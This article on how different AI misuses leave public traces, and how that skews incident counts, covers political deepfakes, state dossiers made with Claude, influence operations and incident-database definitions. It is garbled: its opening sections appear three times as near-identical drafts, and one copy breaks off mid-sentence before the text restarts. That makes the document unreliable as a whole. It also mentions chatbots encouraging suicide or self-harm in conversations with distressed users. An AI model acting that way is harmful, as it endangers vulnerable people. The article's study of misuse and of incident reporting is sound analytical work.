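# Which AI misuses leave public traces and how that skews incident evidence

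## Which AI misuses leave a public trace

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to fake videos of politicians, clone a grandchild's voice to get money out of a grandparent, write malicious software and compile files on dissidents. Researchers and governments who want to know how common each of these misuses is rely mostly on what journalists, victims and bystanders happen to notice. Some misuses are meant to be noticed, while others produce something that only the person who asked for it will ever see. The number of known cases therefore depends both on how often people commit a misuse and on how easily strangers can see it, and these two effects are hard to separate afterwards.

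Two cases from 2026 left very different amounts of public trace. In the first, Spain's main opposition party, the conservative People's Party, posted a campaign video on its social media channels in October, ahead of the general election of 29 November. The video contained deepfakes, AI-generated footage of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Público's *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP tras suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026) named Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, and the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero among the people depicted. According to EITB's *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026), the fake Gómez says she owes her university chair to her husband. Bot Mutiny's *Spain PP Deepfake Ad Draws Legal Complaint* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says the video had nearly 2 million views within days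 and disclosed the use of AI in tiny, nearly transparent type at the bottom of the picture. The party has responded to critics by saying that the video highlights hypocrisy. On 28 October, Cruz Martín's *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo* (2026) reported that Sánchez had confirmed that his wife had filed a legal complaint. The video also has its own entry, with three reports attached, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful AI events. The database's *Incident 989*, which covers an earlier People's Party video from March 2025, links to that entry.

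Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed the other case in September in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A group of users had been using Claude to write dossiers on religious figures across Asia. Anthropic believes they belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. Their targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state labels an "evil cult". Some targets were private citizens. The users collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, and each dossier noted the target's scandals and anything else that might be used as leverage.

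A cardinal who has never seen the dossier about him cannot file a complaint about it. The public knows about these dossiers because the people who made them used a commercial service, and Anthropic, which runs the service, investigated and chose to publish what it found. News stories such as Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) drew on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could not have found the dossiers if the same office had run a model on its own machines.

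### Misuse, incident and trace

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or organisation in a way that harms other people or is meant to. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it in nearly the same way and excludes accidents and malfunctions, but also includes attacks on AI systems themselves. Such attacks matter here only when the attacker then uses the system against somebody.

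*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats a deepfake in a scam as misuse even if the software worked exactly as its makers intended. By contrast, when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court, that is a failure, because nobody wanted the false precedent.

Misuse need not be illegal, and people can disagree about whether a given case counts as misuse. A viewer who accepts the People's Party's defence may call its video satire. Atherton and McGregor usually exclude obvious parody that its maker has labelled as AI-generated, but they include a false video of a candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint. The Spanish party's video had a barely visible label and drew a complaint, so it is much closer to the false video than to the parody.

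"Incident" has two definitions in common use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the official one. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is an AI hazard.

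Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system had a part. (A near harm is, for instance, a voice-clone scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers the money.) An incident database is a public catalogue of such events. An event can be an incident under the OECD's definition without anybody finding out about it, but the database's definition requires somebody to make the allegation in a public document that editors can read. The Chinese dossiers may have been an incident in the OECD's sense for months, if the offices that received them acted on them, but they could not enter an incident database until Anthropic published.

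A trace is any record from which someone other than the user could learn that the misuse took place, even if it sits unread on a company's server for years. Strangers can come across only some traces by themselves. Whether a kind of event leaves such a trace heavily affects its inclusion probability, which is the chance that an event of that kind ends up in a given source.

### Three questions to ask of a misuse

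AI misuses differ in who receives the product. In broadcast misuse, such as a posted deepfake or mass spam, it goes to the public. In targeted misuse, such as a phone call in a cloned voice, it goes to chosen victims or a closed group. In private misuse, only the user or the user's own organisation sees it. Outsiders can count at least some broadcast misuse by watching for it and listing what they find. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported that observers had identified more than 200 AI-made political commercials in the United States. These are not necessarily all misuse, but anyone can watch them and judge. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes one in which a Senate candidate appears to laugh at cards that celebrate the attacks of 11 September 2001. Outsiders can't compile a similar list for private misuse, such as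 a security office's dossiers.

A record of AI misuse may be held by the public, the victim, a platform such as a social network, the AI company, the institution that uses the tool, or only the user. An AI company's records of the accounts and conversations on its own service are called provider logs. These don't exist for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. Sometimes the record holder changes partway through a case. Anthropic describes a consultant who designed a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service with Claude's help. His design work left provider logs, but the finished platform runs on local models inside the country, so banning his account doesn't affect it.

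Record holders also have different reasons to disclose or withhold what they know. The person who misused the AI generally wants the record to disappear. A victim may want redress, or may be too ashamed to ask for it. A company may publish a case to warn others but keep quiet about one that embarrasses it.

The record of an incident may not show that AI was used. A victim may know that she was robbed but not that software wrote the email. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where sixteen investigators and researchers considered this problem for seven feared uses of AI, from scams to election deception. For six of the seven, measuring any change depended on being able to tell that AI had produced the content. The difficulty varies with the medium. Lai and colleagues expect AI-written phishing emails (fraudulent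 messages that seek passwords or money) to be hard to recognize as such. When a scammer fakes the voice or face of someone the victim knows, the victim can usually find out afterwards whether the recording was real.

Labels help less than one might hope, because people can hide them. Thompson (2025), in *Civil Guard and Army Did NOT Enter The Congress of Deputies*, examined a fake clip of Spanish forces arresting lawmakers in parliament. Some copies carried the watermark of Sora, the AI video tool that produced it, but in others someone had covered the watermark with digital stickers, so only some viewers could see that sign of AI.

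The table gives answers to the three questions for eight misuses. The answers describe what usually happens, and "AI company" applies only where the user relied on a hosted service.

| Misuse | Who receives the product | Who holds a record | Does the record show AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake | The public | Viewers, the platform, the person depicted, the AI company | Usually, since the person depicted can deny the scene; a label may confirm it |
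| AI-written spam | The public, or thousands of strangers | Recipients, email and social platforms, the AI company | Rarely from the text alone; yes in provider logs |
| Voice-clone scam | A chosen victim | The victim, the bank, the police if the victim reports it, the AI company | Often, once the victim checks with the real person |
| Sexual deepfake passed round a closed group | The members of the group | The members, the messaging service, the victim if someone tells her | Usually, since the victim knows that no such photo exists |
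| Malware written with AI help | The owners of the attacked machines | Victims and security firms have the program; the AI company has the conversation | Seldom in the program; yes in the conversation |
| AI-assisted surveillance | The user's organisation | The organisation, the AI company | Yes, but the person under surveillance sees neither record |
| Advice on planning violence | The user | The user's device, the AI company | Yes in the conversation; no at the scene of the attack |
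| Abuse imagery made on a home computer | The user, unless he shares it | Nobody but the user, until police seize the computer | Often on the computer itself; less surely in a copy that has left it |

Whether the targeted misuses in the middle of the table become public depends on one person's decision to speak. In 2023 boys and girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo shared AI-generated nude pictures of local schoolgirls. According to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, the case came out after a boy told a 14-year-old on her first day back at school that he had seen a naked photo of her. More than 20 girls came forward, and a group of mothers took up the matter. If the boy had said nothing, the pictures might have kept circulating among people with no wish to report them. Fraud can also stay hidden when the victim says nothing. A pensioner who loses a few hundred dollars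 may tell no one, whereas the $25.6 million AI-assisted scam cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) was bound to show up in somebody's accounts.

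## Which AI misuses leave a public trace

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to fake videos of politicians, clone a grandchild's voice to get money out of a grandparent, write malicious software and compile files on dissidents. Researchers and governments who want to know how common each misuse is rely mostly on what journalists, victims and bystanders happen to notice. Some misuses are meant to be seen, while others produce something that only the person who asked for it will ever see. The number of known cases therefore depends on both how often people commit a given misuse and how easily strangers can see it, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

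Two cases from 2026 differ widely in the public trace they left. In October, Spain's main opposition party, the conservative People's Party, posted a campaign video on its own social media channels ahead of the general election of 29 November. The video contained deepfakes, AI-generated footage of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Público's *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP tras suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026) named Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, and former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero among the people depicted. The fake Gómez says she has her university chair thanks to her husband, according to EITB's *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Spain PP Deepfake Ad Draws Legal Complaint* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says the video had nearly 2 million views within days and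 disclosed its use of AI in tiny, nearly transparent type at the bottom of the picture. The party has responded to critics that the video highlights hypocrisy. On 28 October, Cruz Martín (2026) reported in *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo* that Sánchez had confirmed a legal complaint by his wife. The video also has its own entry, with three reports attached, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful AI events. The database's *Incident 989*, which covers an earlier People's Party video from March 2025, links to that entry.

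The other case came to light in September, when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Users had been writing dossiers with Claude on religious figures across Asia. Anthropic believes these users belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. Their targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult". Some targets were private citizens. The users collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, and in each dossier they noted scandals and anything else that might serve as leverage.

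A cardinal cannot complain about a dossier he has never seen. The public knows about these dossiers because the office that compiled them used Anthropic's commercial service, and Anthropic investigated and chose to publish what it found. News stories such as Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) got their information from Anthropic's report. If the same office had run a model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have detected the activity.

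### Misuse, incident and trace

Misuse is a person's or organisation's deliberate use of an AI system in a way that harms other people or is meant to harm them. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and excludes accidents and malfunctions, but it also includes attacks on AI systems themselves. Under the first, narrower definition, such an attack counts as misuse only if the attacker then uses the system against somebody.

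Misuse differs from failure. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats a deepfake in a scam as misuse even if the software worked exactly as designed. A legal drafting tool that invents a precedent, which a lawyer then files in court, is a failure because nobody wanted the false precedent.

Misuse need not be illegal, and people can disagree about whether a given case counts as misuse. A viewer who accepts the People's Party's defence may call its video satire. Atherton and McGregor usually leave out obvious parody labelled as AI-generated by its maker, but they include a false video of a candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint. The Spanish video had a barely visible label and drew a complaint, so it is much closer to the false video than to the parody.

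"Incident" has two definitions in common use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the official one. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

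Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system had a part. A near harm is, for instance, a voice-clone scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers the money. For an event to count under the database's definition, somebody has to allege the harm in a public document that editors can read. The OECD's definition also covers incidents that nobody has found out about. The Chinese dossiers may have been an incident in the OECD's sense for months, if the offices that received them acted on them, but they could not be added to an incident database, a public catalogue of such allegations, until Anthropic published.

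A trace is any record from which someone other than the user could learn that the misuse took place, even if it sits unread on a company's server for years. Only some traces are where strangers can come across them. The chance that an event of a given kind ends up in a given source, called its inclusion probability, depends heavily on where its traces are.

### Three questions to ask of a misuse

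AI misuse can be classified by who receives the product. Broadcast misuse, such as a posted deepfake or mass spam, reaches the public. Targeted misuse reaches chosen victims or a closed group, and the standard example is a phone call in a cloned voice. In private misuse, only the user or the user's own organisation sees the product. Outsiders can count at least some broadcast misuse by watching for it and listing what they find. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports a tally of more than 200 AI-made political commercials in the United States. Not all of them are necessarily misuse, but anyone can watch them and judge. In one, described in *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (eNCA, 2026), a Senate candidate appears to laugh at cards that celebrate the attacks of 11 September 2001. Outsiders cannot compile a similar list of private misuse, such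 as dossiers that a security office produces with AI.

A record of misuse may be held by the public, the victim, a platform such as a social network, the AI company, the institution that uses the tool, or only the user. Provider logs are an AI company's records of the accounts and conversations on its own service. They don't exist for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. Sometimes the record holder changes partway through a misuse. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to help design a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. His use of Claude left provider logs, but the finished platform runs on local models, so banning his account had no effect on it.

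Record holders also have different reasons to disclose a misuse or keep it private. A victim may want redress, or may be too ashamed to ask for it. A company may publish one case to warn others and keep quiet about another that embarrasses it. The person who misused the AI would generally want the record deleted.

A record of a crime may not show that AI was used, because a victim can know she was robbed without knowing that software wrote the email. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where sixteen investigators and researchers discussed this problem across seven areas of concern, from scams to elections. In six of the seven, measuring any change depended on being able to tell that AI had produced the content. This is harder for some media than others. Lai and colleagues expect AI-written phishing emails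 (fraudulent messages that seek passwords or money) to be hard to identify. When a scammer has faked the voice or face of someone the victim knows, the victim can usually find out afterwards whether the recording was real.

Labels on AI-generated videos are of limited help because people can hide them. Thompson (2025), in *Civil Guard and Army Did NOT Enter The Congress of Deputies*, examined a fake clip of Spanish forces entering parliament to arrest lawmakers. Some copies carried the watermark of Sora, an AI video tool, but in others someone had covered it with digital stickers, so only some viewers could see it.

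The answers below describe what usually happens with eight common misuses. "AI company" applies only where the user relied on a hosted service.

| Misuse | Who receives the product | Who holds a record | Does the record show AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake | The public | Viewers, the platform, the person depicted, the AI company | Usually, since the person depicted can deny the scene; a label may confirm it |
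| AI-written spam | The public, or thousands of strangers | Recipients, email and social platforms, the AI company | Rarely from the text alone; yes in provider logs |
| Voice-clone scam | A chosen victim | The victim, the bank, the police if the victim reports it, the AI company | Often, once the victim checks with the real person |
| Sexual deepfake passed round a closed group | The members of the group | The members, the messaging service, the victim if someone tells her | Usually, since the victim knows that no such photo exists |
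| Malware written with AI help | The owners of the attacked machines | Victims and security firms have the program; the AI company has the conversation | Seldom in the program; yes in the conversation |
| AI-assisted surveillance | The user's organisation | The organisation, the AI company | Yes, but the person under surveillance sees neither record |
| Advice on planning violence | The user | The user, the AI company | Yes in the conversation; no at the scene of the attack |
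| Abuse imagery made on a home computer | The user, unless he shares it | Nobody but the user, until police seize the computer | Often on the computer itself; less surely in a copy that has left it |

Targeted misuse often comes to light because one person decides to speak. In 2023, AI-generated nude pictures of local schoolgirls circulated in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. Press reports in the AI Incident Database describe a boy telling a 14-year-old, on her first day back at school, that he had seen a naked photo of her. More than 20 girls came forward, and a group of mothers took up the matter. If everyone who received the pictures had kept quiet, they might have continued to circulate unreported. The size of a financial loss also affects whether it becomes known. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites an AI-assisted scam that took $25.6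 million, a loss too large to go unnoticed, but a pensioner who loses a few hundred may tell no one.

### Mixed cases

Text can be public without showing that an AI wrote it. Anthropic found an account producing tweets on Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator told Claude to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment. Anyone on the platform could read the posts but had no particular reason to think a machine had drafted them, and it took AI companies' private records to expose the campaign. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tipped it off about activity on OpenAI's own service.

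Malware can also be found without anyone learning whether AI helped write it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 67.3% of which used AI to write malware. That percentage covers only attackers whom one company caught, and doesn't measure how much of the malware in circulation was made with AI. Victims can't supply that figure, because even if they find the program, its code doesn't record who or what wrote it.

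With violence the gap is wider still, because the AI's advice is not part of the act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that AI systems have assisted in planning explosives attacks. An explosion is highly public, but the debris doesn't show whether the attacker used a chatbot. Someone has to search the attacker's phone or account, or the AI company has to search its logs and disclose what it finds. Otherwise, the attack is recorded without the AI's role in it. If the attacker abandons the plan, there is no attack to investigate.

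A broadcast campaign usually also has stages that the public doesn't see. Anthropic traced one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its broadcast misuse consisted of posting videos of AI-generated spokespeople styled to look like ordinary Iranians. In a targeted misuse, the operators had Claude imitate a real activist, after reading some 8,400 of his posts, and hold live conversations with his contacts, who to Anthropic's knowledge did not realise that AI was involved. They also used roughly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran, a private misuse that was arguably the most dangerous of the three for the people concerned. An outsider who spotted the fake spokespeople would have recorded a propaganda campaign and missed the dossiers. Anthropic describes a similar mixture in an operation that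 it links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which had about 300 fake influencer accounts in public and, out of view, personal files on members of the European Parliament and journalists.

### Harm from private use

People also come to harm through their own use of AI without anybody intending it. For example, someone in a crisis may confide in a chatbot that encourages thoughts of suicide or fails to discourage them. This is harm from private use rather than misuse in the strict sense, because nobody has used AI against another person. A private chat does involve misuse if the operator set it up to exploit the user. Anthropic's report also mentions a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users, and a person who confides in one of those apps is a victim of the operator's misuse.

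Harm from private use hides in much the same way as private misuse. Lai and colleagues give the example of a patient who diagnoses himself with a chatbot: the answer may never go further than his screen, and he may be unable to confirm later that he relied on it. A good deal of this harm also builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that

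## Which AI misuses leave a public trace

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to fake videos of politicians, clone a grandchild's voice to get money out of a grandparent, write malicious software and compile files on dissidents. To learn how common each misuse is, researchers and governments rely mostly on what journalists, victims and bystanders happen to notice. Some misuses are meant to be seen, but others produce something that only the person who asked for it will ever see. The number of known cases therefore depends on both how often people commit a misuse and how easily strangers can see it, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

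One AI misuse from October 2026 left an extensive public trace. Spain's main opposition party, the conservative People's Party, posted a campaign video on its social media channels ahead of the general election of 29 November. The video contained deepfakes, AI-generated footage of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Público's *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP tras suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026) named Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, and the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero among the people depicted. According to EITB's *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026), the fake Gómez states that she has her university chair thanks to her husband. Bot Mutiny's *Spain PP Deepfake Ad Draws Legal Complaint* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, put the video at nearly 2 million views within days and noted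 that it disclosed the use of AI in tiny, nearly transparent type at the bottom of the picture. The party has responded to critics that the video highlights hypocrisy. Cruz Martín's *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo* (2026) reported on 28 October that Sánchez had confirmed a legal complaint by his wife. The video also has its own entry, with three reports attached, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful AI events. The database's *Incident 989*, which covers an earlier People's Party video from March 2025, links to that entry.

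Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed the other case in September in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A group of users had been using Claude to write dossiers on religious figures across Asia. Anthropic believes they belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. Their targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult". Some targets were private citizens. The users collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, and each dossier noted the target's scandals and anything else that might serve as leverage.

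A cardinal cannot file a complaint about a dossier he has never seen. The public knows about these dossiers because the office that wrote them typed its requests into Anthropic's commercial service, and Anthropic investigated and chose to publish what it found. News stories such as Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) are based on Anthropic's report. If the office had run a model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no requests to find.

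### Misuse, incident and trace

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person or an organisation, in a way that harms or is meant to harm other people. The definition in *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is nearly the same. It excludes accidents and malfunctions but includes attacks on AI systems themselves. Under the narrower definition used here, such an attack is misuse only if the attacker then uses the system against somebody.

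Misuse differs from failure. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, treat a deepfake in a scam as misuse even if the software did exactly what its makers built it to do. When a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court, that is a failure, because nobody wanted the false precedent.

Misuse need not be illegal, and people can disagree about whether a given case counts as misuse. A viewer who accepts the People's Party's defence may call its video satire. Atherton and McGregor usually leave out obvious parody that its maker has labelled as AI-generated, but they include a false video of a candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint. The party's video had a barely visible label and prompted a complaint, so it is much closer to the false video than to the parody.

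"Incident" has two definitions in common use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the official one: an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

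An incident database is a public catalogue of AI incidents, which Atherton and McGregor define as *alleged* harms or near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system had a part. A near harm is, for instance, a voice-clone scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers the money. Their definition requires somebody to make the allegation in a public document that editors can read, whereas an incident under the OECD's definition can happen without anybody finding out. The Chinese dossiers may have been an incident in the OECD's sense for months, if the offices that received them acted on them, but they couldn't be included in an incident database until Anthropic published.

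A trace is any record from which someone other than the user could learn that the misuse took place. Only some traces are public, and a trace may sit on a company's server for years without anyone reading it. The chance that an event of a given kind appears in a given source, called its inclusion probability, depends heavily on where its traces are.

### Three questions to ask of a misuse

AI misuse can be sorted by who receives the product. Broadcast misuse, such as a posted deepfake or mass spam, reaches the public. Targeted misuse, such as a phone call in a cloned voice, reaches chosen victims or a closed group. In private misuse, such as a security office compiling dossiers, only the user or the user's own organisation sees the product. Outsiders can count at least some broadcast misuse by watching for it and listing what they find. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the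 midterms campaign* (2026) reported a tally of more than 200 AI-made political commercials in the United States. Not all of them are necessarily misuse, but anyone can watch them and judge. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes one in which a Senate candidate appears to laugh at cards that celebrate the attacks of 11 September 2001. Outsiders cannot make a similar list of a security office's dossiers because they never see them.

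The holder of a record of misuse may be the public, the victim, a platform such as a social network, the AI company, the institution that uses the tool, or only the user. Provider logs are an AI company's records of the accounts and conversations on its own service. The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs when people download the parameters and run the model themselves. Sometimes the record holder changes partway through a misuse. Anthropic describes a consultant who designed a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service with Claude's help. His design work left provider logs, but the finished platform runs on local models, and banning his account had no effect on it.

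Record holders also have different reasons to disclose misuse or keep quiet about it. A victim may seek redress or be too ashamed to ask for it. A company may publish one case to warn others but withhold another that embarrasses it. The person who misused the AI generally wants the record to disappear.

The record of an incident may not show that AI was used. A victim may know that somebody robbed her but not that software wrote the email. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, put this problem to a workshop of sixteen investigators and researchers, who considered seven areas of concern, from scams to elections. In six of them, measuring any change depended on being able to tell that AI had produced the content. The difficulty varies with the medium. Lai and colleagues expect AI-written phishing emails (fraudulent messages that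 seek passwords or money) to be hard to identify. When a scammer fakes the voice or face of someone the victim knows, the victim can usually find out afterwards whether the recording was real.

Labels are of limited help because people can cover them. Thompson (2025), in *Civil Guard and Army Did NOT Enter The Congress of Deputies*, examined a fake clip of Spanish forces entering parliament to arrest lawmakers. Some copies showed the watermark of Sora, an AI video tool, but in others someone had covered it with digital stickers.

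The answers below cover eight common misuses. They describe what usually happens, and "AI company" applies only where the user relied on a hosted service.

| Misuse | Who receives the product | Who holds a record | Does the record show AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake | The public | Viewers, the platform, the person depicted, the AI company | Usually, since the person depicted can deny the scene; a label may confirm it |
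| AI-written spam | The public, or thousands of strangers | Recipients, email and social platforms, the AI company | Rarely from the text alone; yes in provider logs |
| Voice-clone scam | A chosen victim | The victim, the bank, the police if the victim reports it, the AI company | Often, once the victim checks with the real person |
| Sexual deepfake passed round a closed group | The members of the group | The members, the messaging service, the victim if someone tells her | Usually, since the victim knows that no such photo exists |
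| Malware written with AI help | The owners of the attacked machines | Victims and security firms have the program; the AI company has the conversation | Seldom in the program; yes in the conversation |
| AI-assisted surveillance | The user's organisation | The organisation, the AI company | Yes, but the person under surveillance sees neither record |
| Advice on planning violence | The user | The user, the AI company | Yes in the conversation; no at the scene of the attack |
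| Abuse imagery made on a home computer | The user, unless he shares it | Nobody but the user, until police seize the computer | Often on the computer itself; less surely in a copy that has left it |

Targeted misuse often comes to light because one person speaks up. In 2023, AI-generated nude pictures of local schoolgirls circulated in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. Press reports in the AI Incident Database describe a boy telling a 14-year-old, on her first day back at school, that he had seen a naked photo of her. More than 20 girls came forward, and a group of mothers took up the matter. The pictures might have kept circulating unreported if everyone who received them had kept quiet. The size of a financial loss can also affect whether it becomes public. A pensioner who loses a few hundred dollars may tell no one, but the $25.6 million taken in an AI-assisted scam cited in *Designing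 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) was too large a loss to go unnoticed.

### Mixed cases

Readers of a public post often can't tell that an AI wrote it. Anthropic found an account that used Claude to write tweets on Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator told Claude to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments. Anyone on the platform could read the posts, but readers had no particular reason to think a machine had drafted them. The campaign was exposed through AI companies' private records, and Anthropic began to look only after a tip from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about activity on OpenAI's service.

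Malware, too, can be found without any sign of whether AI helped write it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 67.3% of which used AI to write malware. That figure covers only attackers whom one company caught, and is not an estimate of how much malware in circulation was written with AI. Victims can't supply that estimate because, even if they find the malware, its code doesn't record who or what wrote it.

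The gap is even wider for violence, because people see the attack but not the AI advice behind it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that AI systems have assisted in planning explosives attacks. The debris from an explosion doesn't show whether the attacker used a chatbot, so someone has to search the attacker's phone or account, or the AI company has to search its logs and report what it finds. Otherwise, the attack is recorded without AI's role in it. If the attacker abandons the plan, there is no attack to investigate.

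A broadcast campaign can also involve targeted and private misuse. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group. Its operators broadcast videos of AI-generated spokespeople styled to look like average Iranians. For targeted misuse, they had Claude read some 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live conversations with his contacts, who to Anthropic's knowledge did not realise that AI was involved. They also privately built psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran from roughly 52,000 archived messages, which was arguably the most dangerous part for the people concerned. An outsider who spotted the fake spokespeople would have recorded a propaganda campaign and missed the dossiers. Anthropic links a similar operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. That operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts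 in public and kept private files on journalists and members of the European Parliament.

### Harm from private use

People are also harmed by their own use of AI without anyone intending it. Suppose someone in a crisis confides in a chatbot, and it encourages thoughts of suicide or fails to discourage them. This is harm from private use rather than misuse in the strict sense, because nobody has used AI against another person. The distinction depends on who is behind the conversation. Anthropic's report also mentions a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. A lonely person who confides in one of those apps is a victim of misuse, even though the chat is private.

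Harm from private use can go unseen, much as private misuse does. Lai and colleagues note that when patients diagnose themselves with a chatbot, no one else may see the answer, and the patients may be unable to confirm later that AI informed their decision. Much of this harm also builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single reportable event. The study's data also include no accounts from children themselves, and every case reached the researchers through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

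This is a reason to be cautious about one finding from public incident reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people other than the user. That may also be true of harm in general, but someone harmed by another person's deepfake can point to an event and a culprit, which someone who has slowly come to depend on a chatbot cannot do. Li and colleagues say that their data probably do not represent the real scope or frequency of harm.

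Even so, harm from private use is better measured than private misuse. Users who come to harm have less reason to hide it than spies or blackmailers do, so researchers can ask them. Bereaved families sue, and AI companies sometimes publish figures on users in distress. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how much company figures can matter in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the twelve concern individuals and add almost nothing to that estimate. Most of it presumably comes from the three entries that each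 cover many users, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

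## How an event reaches the record, and what that does to counts

The gap between twelve database entries and tens of thousands of harmful chatbot conversations develops in stages. Somebody has to notice a harm, work out that AI played a part and keep some evidence, and most events drop out before a database editor hears of them. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the April version of their paper on incident monitoring, lists six such stages, which it calls filters. The list was meant for all AI incidents, including accidents, but the filters apply equally well to deliberate misuse.

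### The six filters

Someone has to notice an event before it can be recorded. A party that posts a deepfake wants people to see it, so the harm has witnesses from the start. A dossier on a cardinal can cause harm unnoticed. If someone uses it to pressure him, he learns that a stranger knows his secrets, but he may still think a colleague revealed them.

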